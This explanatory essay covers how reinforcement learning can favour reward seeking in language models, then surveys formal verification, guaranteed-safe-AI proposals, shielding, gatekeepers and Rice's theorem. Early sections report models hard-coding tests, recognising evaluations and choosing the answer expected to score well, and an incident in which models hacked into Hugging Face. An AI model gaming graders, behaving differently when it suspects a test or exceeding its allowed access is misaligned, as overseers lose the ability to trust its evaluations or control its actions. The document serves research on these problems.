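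Suppose a quarter of a model's answers are right. In 20% of all answers, the model solves the problem, and in 5% it gets the right answer by working out what the grader rewards. An exact checker rewards both kinds equally, so each has an advantage of about +1.73. Leaving out the constant, each kind's gain is its share of all answers times that advantage, which is 0.35 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both grow at the expense of wrong answers, but the one that was more common at the start grows faster, and the checker has no influence over which one that is.

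Training on many kinds of task can favour reward seeking (working out what the grader wants) over specialised tricks, because a trick is strengthened only by the kind of task it works on, while reward seeking is useful for all of them. Suppose 1,000 batches are divided equally among N kinds of task, each specialised trick appears in 20% of answers to its own kind, and reward seeking appears in 1% of all answers. If the advantages were equal and these shares stayed fixed, reward seeking would gain 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units of strength and each trick would gain (1,000/N) × 0.2 = 200/N, so reward seeking would gain more if there were more than 20 kinds of task. If it started at 0.5% of answers, it would need more than 40 kinds. In real training the shares change from batch to batch, so the numbers would differ.

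Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reports a similar tradeoff in a toy model, where enough variety in training can let reward seeking dominate even when it starts out rarer.

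Training on varied environments favors general strategies over narrow ones, but reward seeking and honestly trying to do what the user asked are both general strategies. For reward seeking to win out, it must earn more reward or be more common when training starts. A reward-seeking model can earn more than an honest one when a test suite accepts wrong programs. If the checker is exact and the specification is complete, equally capable models earn the same reward.

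### What the checker leaves undecided

An exact checker removes the reward for wrong answers, but it doesn't determine why a model gives right ones. A model that would have hard-coded the tests may stop because hard-coding no longer works, and would start again if it expected not to be caught. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues warn that even with a perfect grader, a model could behave badly in settings where there is no grading or where grading no longer has any influence. Many medical, legal and policy questions arise in such settings.

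Meinke illustrates this danger with an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high reward.

Developers can also train for good conduct directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits such as truthfulness. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in domains the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging evidence that good conduct can carry over when the reward targets it. But an exact checker can't score truthfulness in an open-ended conversation, so such training generally has to rely on judgement, with the weaknesses described earlier.

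Good benchmark results also don't show why the model behaves well, since the late version of o3 was mostly honest when the documents said honesty earned the reward. A more informative test would lead the model to believe its grader rewards something other than honesty, then check whether it stays honest. This can fail if the model notices the test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected that choice to score well.

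## Can software or an AI system be proved safe?

Behavioural tests such as the reward-seeking experiments cover only the situations that researchers try. A formal proof can cover every situation, if someone can state precisely what must never happen. Programmers have been writing such proofs for ordinary software for decades, and some researchers want similar ones for AI systems.

### One kernel in 20 person-years

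The standard example of software proved correct is seL4, an operating system kernel, the part that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that the code does what its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Hardly anyone could pay for that much work on ordinary software.

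In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because language models can write the proofs and a proof checker catches their mistakes. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Less than a year later, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced the proofs mentioned earlier for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. OSS-Fuzz has one or more entry points for each library, which are small test programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to part of the library.

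*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no fuzzer could try them all. Claude proved the theorems for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at a billion lines.

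The theorems hold for a mathematical model of a computer, which makes these assumptions:

- The program runs on a RISC-V processor, an open chip design.
- It does only one thing at a time and comes as a single file containing all the code it needs.
- It has a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux responds to its requests as the model describes.

Claude also patched some bugs along the way, and a proof that depended on a patch applies only to the repaired code.

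Taking the specifications from existing tests left less room to choose statements just because they were easy to prove. Anthropic also published specifications for the programs it couldn't verify, along with previously unpublished trusted components, and invited outsiders to check the work. So independent review had yet to happen when the company announced the result.

The theorems don't establish that the libraries work correctly. A compression library that returned the wrong file would satisfy its theorem as long as it exited normally. The theorems also don't cover parts of a library that the entry points never reach.

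### Moving the proofs to ordinary computers

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard library, glibc, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). The compiler produces different machine code for those processors, so the theorems don't apply to that code. The theorems are still some evidence about the shared source code, since many memory errors would show up on any processor.

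Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's team published what it believes is the first proof about a complete program on x86. The program was small, but a large part of the difficulty came from the code that glibc runs before the program itself starts. For instance, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V library and 316 in the version of glibc the team had to analyse. The theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, but limits what it can output if it does. It also assumes a specific processor model and that nothing outside the program interferes.

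Proofs about machine code are harder than proofs about source code, but they require trusting less unverified software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports the verified program, and the proof didn't cover the runtime. A proof about a self-contained machine-code file has to cover this supporting code, and it removes the need to trust the compiler.

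Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program have been proved. When verification took years, expert reviewers and other researchers who built on the work had time to examine the specifications, and even then some verified systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of verified software by a thousand, far more than those reviewers can read.

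### Signal's protocol

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is more ambitious because it proves more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties for the code that sets up and encrypts conversations. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a break-in.

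People guided one AI agent in writing the specifications in Lean, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean's kernel had to check each proof against the approved specification, so the proving agents couldn't succeed by weakening the specification. The work was divided in the same way as for the Riemann hypothesis, but here the trusted part is about 26,000 lines long, three times the length of seL4's source code. It includes a model of the processor.

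EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team also tested its specifications by putting two historical bugs back into test versions of the program and proving that each violated a security theorem. A specification too weak to exclude those bugs would have failed this test. Two bugs are a small sample, but other projects could easily copy the method.

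The proofs cover one-to-one conversations in a small test program that uses Signal's library. They leave out key generation and assume the underlying cryptography is secure. The agents marked about 1% of the code for closer human review.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All these proofs are about what happens inside a computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending the approach to the effects an AI system has on the world. Their proposal has three parts:

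- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a self-driving car approaching a stationary obstacle, the world model might be that the brakes reduce the car's speed by at least 4 metres per second every second, that the accelerator raises it by at most 2, and that the controller chooses between them every tenth of a second. The specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle.

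To prove this, the verifier needs a condition that is true at the start and that none of the controller's actions can make false. In this model, a car travelling at v metres per second can always stop within v²/8 metres, which is 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The condition is that the obstacle is farther away than this stopping distance. Braking keeps this condition true. Accelerating from 20 metres per second for a tenth of a second covers about 2 metres and raises the stopping distance to about 51, so the controller may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 53 metres away. A controller that follows the same rule at every speed, and otherwise brakes, never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

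Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees, such as a proof that the probability of harm stays below some limit. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to build the tools for this. Under its plan, AI systems would help experts write world models and specifications, and a "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within limits proved safe.

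### Incomplete models and undefined harm

The car's guarantee holds only if its world model is accurate. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would then need 100 metres to stop, twice the distance the model predicts. The theorem would still be true of the model, but the real car would hit the obstacle. An engineer can add ice, worn tyres and steep hills to the model, but can't prove that it includes every condition that matters.

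Some of the missing facts may not exist yet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that helps a drug company optimise how a medicine binds to a protein. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, which makes the same knowledge dangerous. A world model written before the pathogen appeared could not have included it.

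Harm is also much harder to define than a collision. Großmann separates three difficulties: deciding which values an AI system should follow, finding out what people actually want, and keeping up as their values change, possibly because of the AI itself. Some philosophers suggest using principles produced by a fair process instead of a fixed list of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but notes that someone must then define a fair process.

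Systems that are each guaranteed safe may still be unsafe together. Two cars could each be validly proved never to hit stationary obstacles and still hit each other, because the world model used in the proofs contains no other moving cars. Großmann similarly argues that, across society as a whole, well-behaved AI systems may cause harm through competition and feedback.

### Why large networks are hard to verify

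Suppose a neural network drives the car. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are "on", meaning their input is positive, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of on and off, and large language models have millions of units.

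Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast in every case. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. The corresponding problem is harder still for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models. These results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that narrow goals can be achieved under restricted conditions.

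Faster verification wouldn't help with a vague goal. Nobody knows how to write "this network is honest" as a statement about its units, so there is nothing for a verification program to prove.

### Checking the controller instead

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that nobody has to verify the network. In the car, the network can propose an action every tenth of a second, and a few lines of code can check whether accelerating would leave enough room to stop. If it wouldn't, the code brakes instead. The proof covers that code and doesn't depend on the network, so the guarantee would be the same if the network were enormous or badly trained, or if it always proposed the action most likely to cause a crash. Researchers call this technique shielding.

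When an AI system produces a program or a design, people can check it before using it. Lean checked the Signal proofs, so nobody verified the networks that wrote them.

This is a good answer to the objection about computation, but it doesn't answer the other two. A shield still needs a correct world model and a specification of harm. It also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a system that manages a power grid can't simply switch the grid off. If the output is advice, its effects depend on what people do with it, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of that.

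### Rice's theorem

Several papers from 2026 argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. They build on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens a certain safe. Given any program M, a programmer could write a second program that first runs M in isolation and then, if M halts, opens the safe. The second program opens the safe exactly when M halts, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar argument works for other kinds of behaviour. It doesn't work for facts about a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

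*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so proving that the program is safe, meaning that it never opens the safe, would prove the conjecture. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but that does not prove it is safe.

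Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and lets them run only if they follow the rules. If the rule is never to open the safe, a finite record can confirm every violation, but no set of checkable proof rules can confirm every program that complies. If the rule is to answer every request eventually, neither compliance nor violation always has a finite proof. A time limit makes every rule decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit, but for some programs no method is much faster.

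### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem is about a checker that must give the right verdict on every program. An overseer can instead require a proof with each program and reject any program without one, as with the halting certificates described earlier. The overseer would then reject the Goldbach program even if it is safe, but this would matter little, because anyone who wanted a useful program could ask for one without the Goldbach search.

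Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion. The paper proves that a gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. The paper doesn't claim that deployed AI agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstacle rarely mattered, and exposing it took programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper. A hostile AI could write such programs, but a gatekeeper that requires a proof would reject them.

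In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that no AI system can be both truly general and provably safe while it keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone might verify a fixed system at one moment, but argues that if the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version will still be safe. On this argument, lasting proofs are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

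The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The network in the shielded car could retrain itself every night and drive differently the next day, and the proof would still hold as long as the shield stayed the same. A system could also require a proof that a new version of itself keeps the property before adopting it. It would reject some safe changes, but it could still change.

A supervisor that has to work out for itself whether a general AI is safe must be a general AI too, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A related argument extends this to every supervisor, but a proof checker is an exception, because it only has to check a proof of safety that something else has found. Lean's kernel, for example, can check mathematical proofs that it could not find.

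Gumbau Mezquita also considers whether the finite size of real computers avoids the problem. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all, but any realistic machine has far too many. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold for every possible finite machine. However, a developer usually needs a proof about only one machine, and Claude's 239 proofs cover far more inputs than anyone could try one by one. Programmers had written that software with a structure that proofs can use. Nobody has found comparable structure in a large neural network.

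### The cost in generality

Gumbau Mezquita describes shielding and proof-carrying code as sacrifices, because each gives up some of the changes a system can make, a limit on how long checking takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. That description is fair, though how much each gives up depends on the task.

The shield can make the car more cautious than it needs to be. If the brakes are twice as good as the model assumes, the car could stop from 20 metres per second in 25 metres, but the shield still requires 50. A more accurate model would recover some of that distance, at the risk of being wrong when conditions are bad. Requiring proofs for software limits developers to programs that someone can prove things about. Anthropic's list of specifications without proofs shows that even Claude couldn't do this for every program it tried.

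Requiring proofs would limit a general assistant the most, because people value it for handling requests that nobody anticipated. Developers could prove that the software around the model never sends a file outside the company or spends more than a set amount, if the model has no other way to do either. They couldn't prove in the same way that the assistant's medical advice is sound or that its research plan is safe to follow. They would have to leave most of that work to people, or let the assistant do it without a guarantee.
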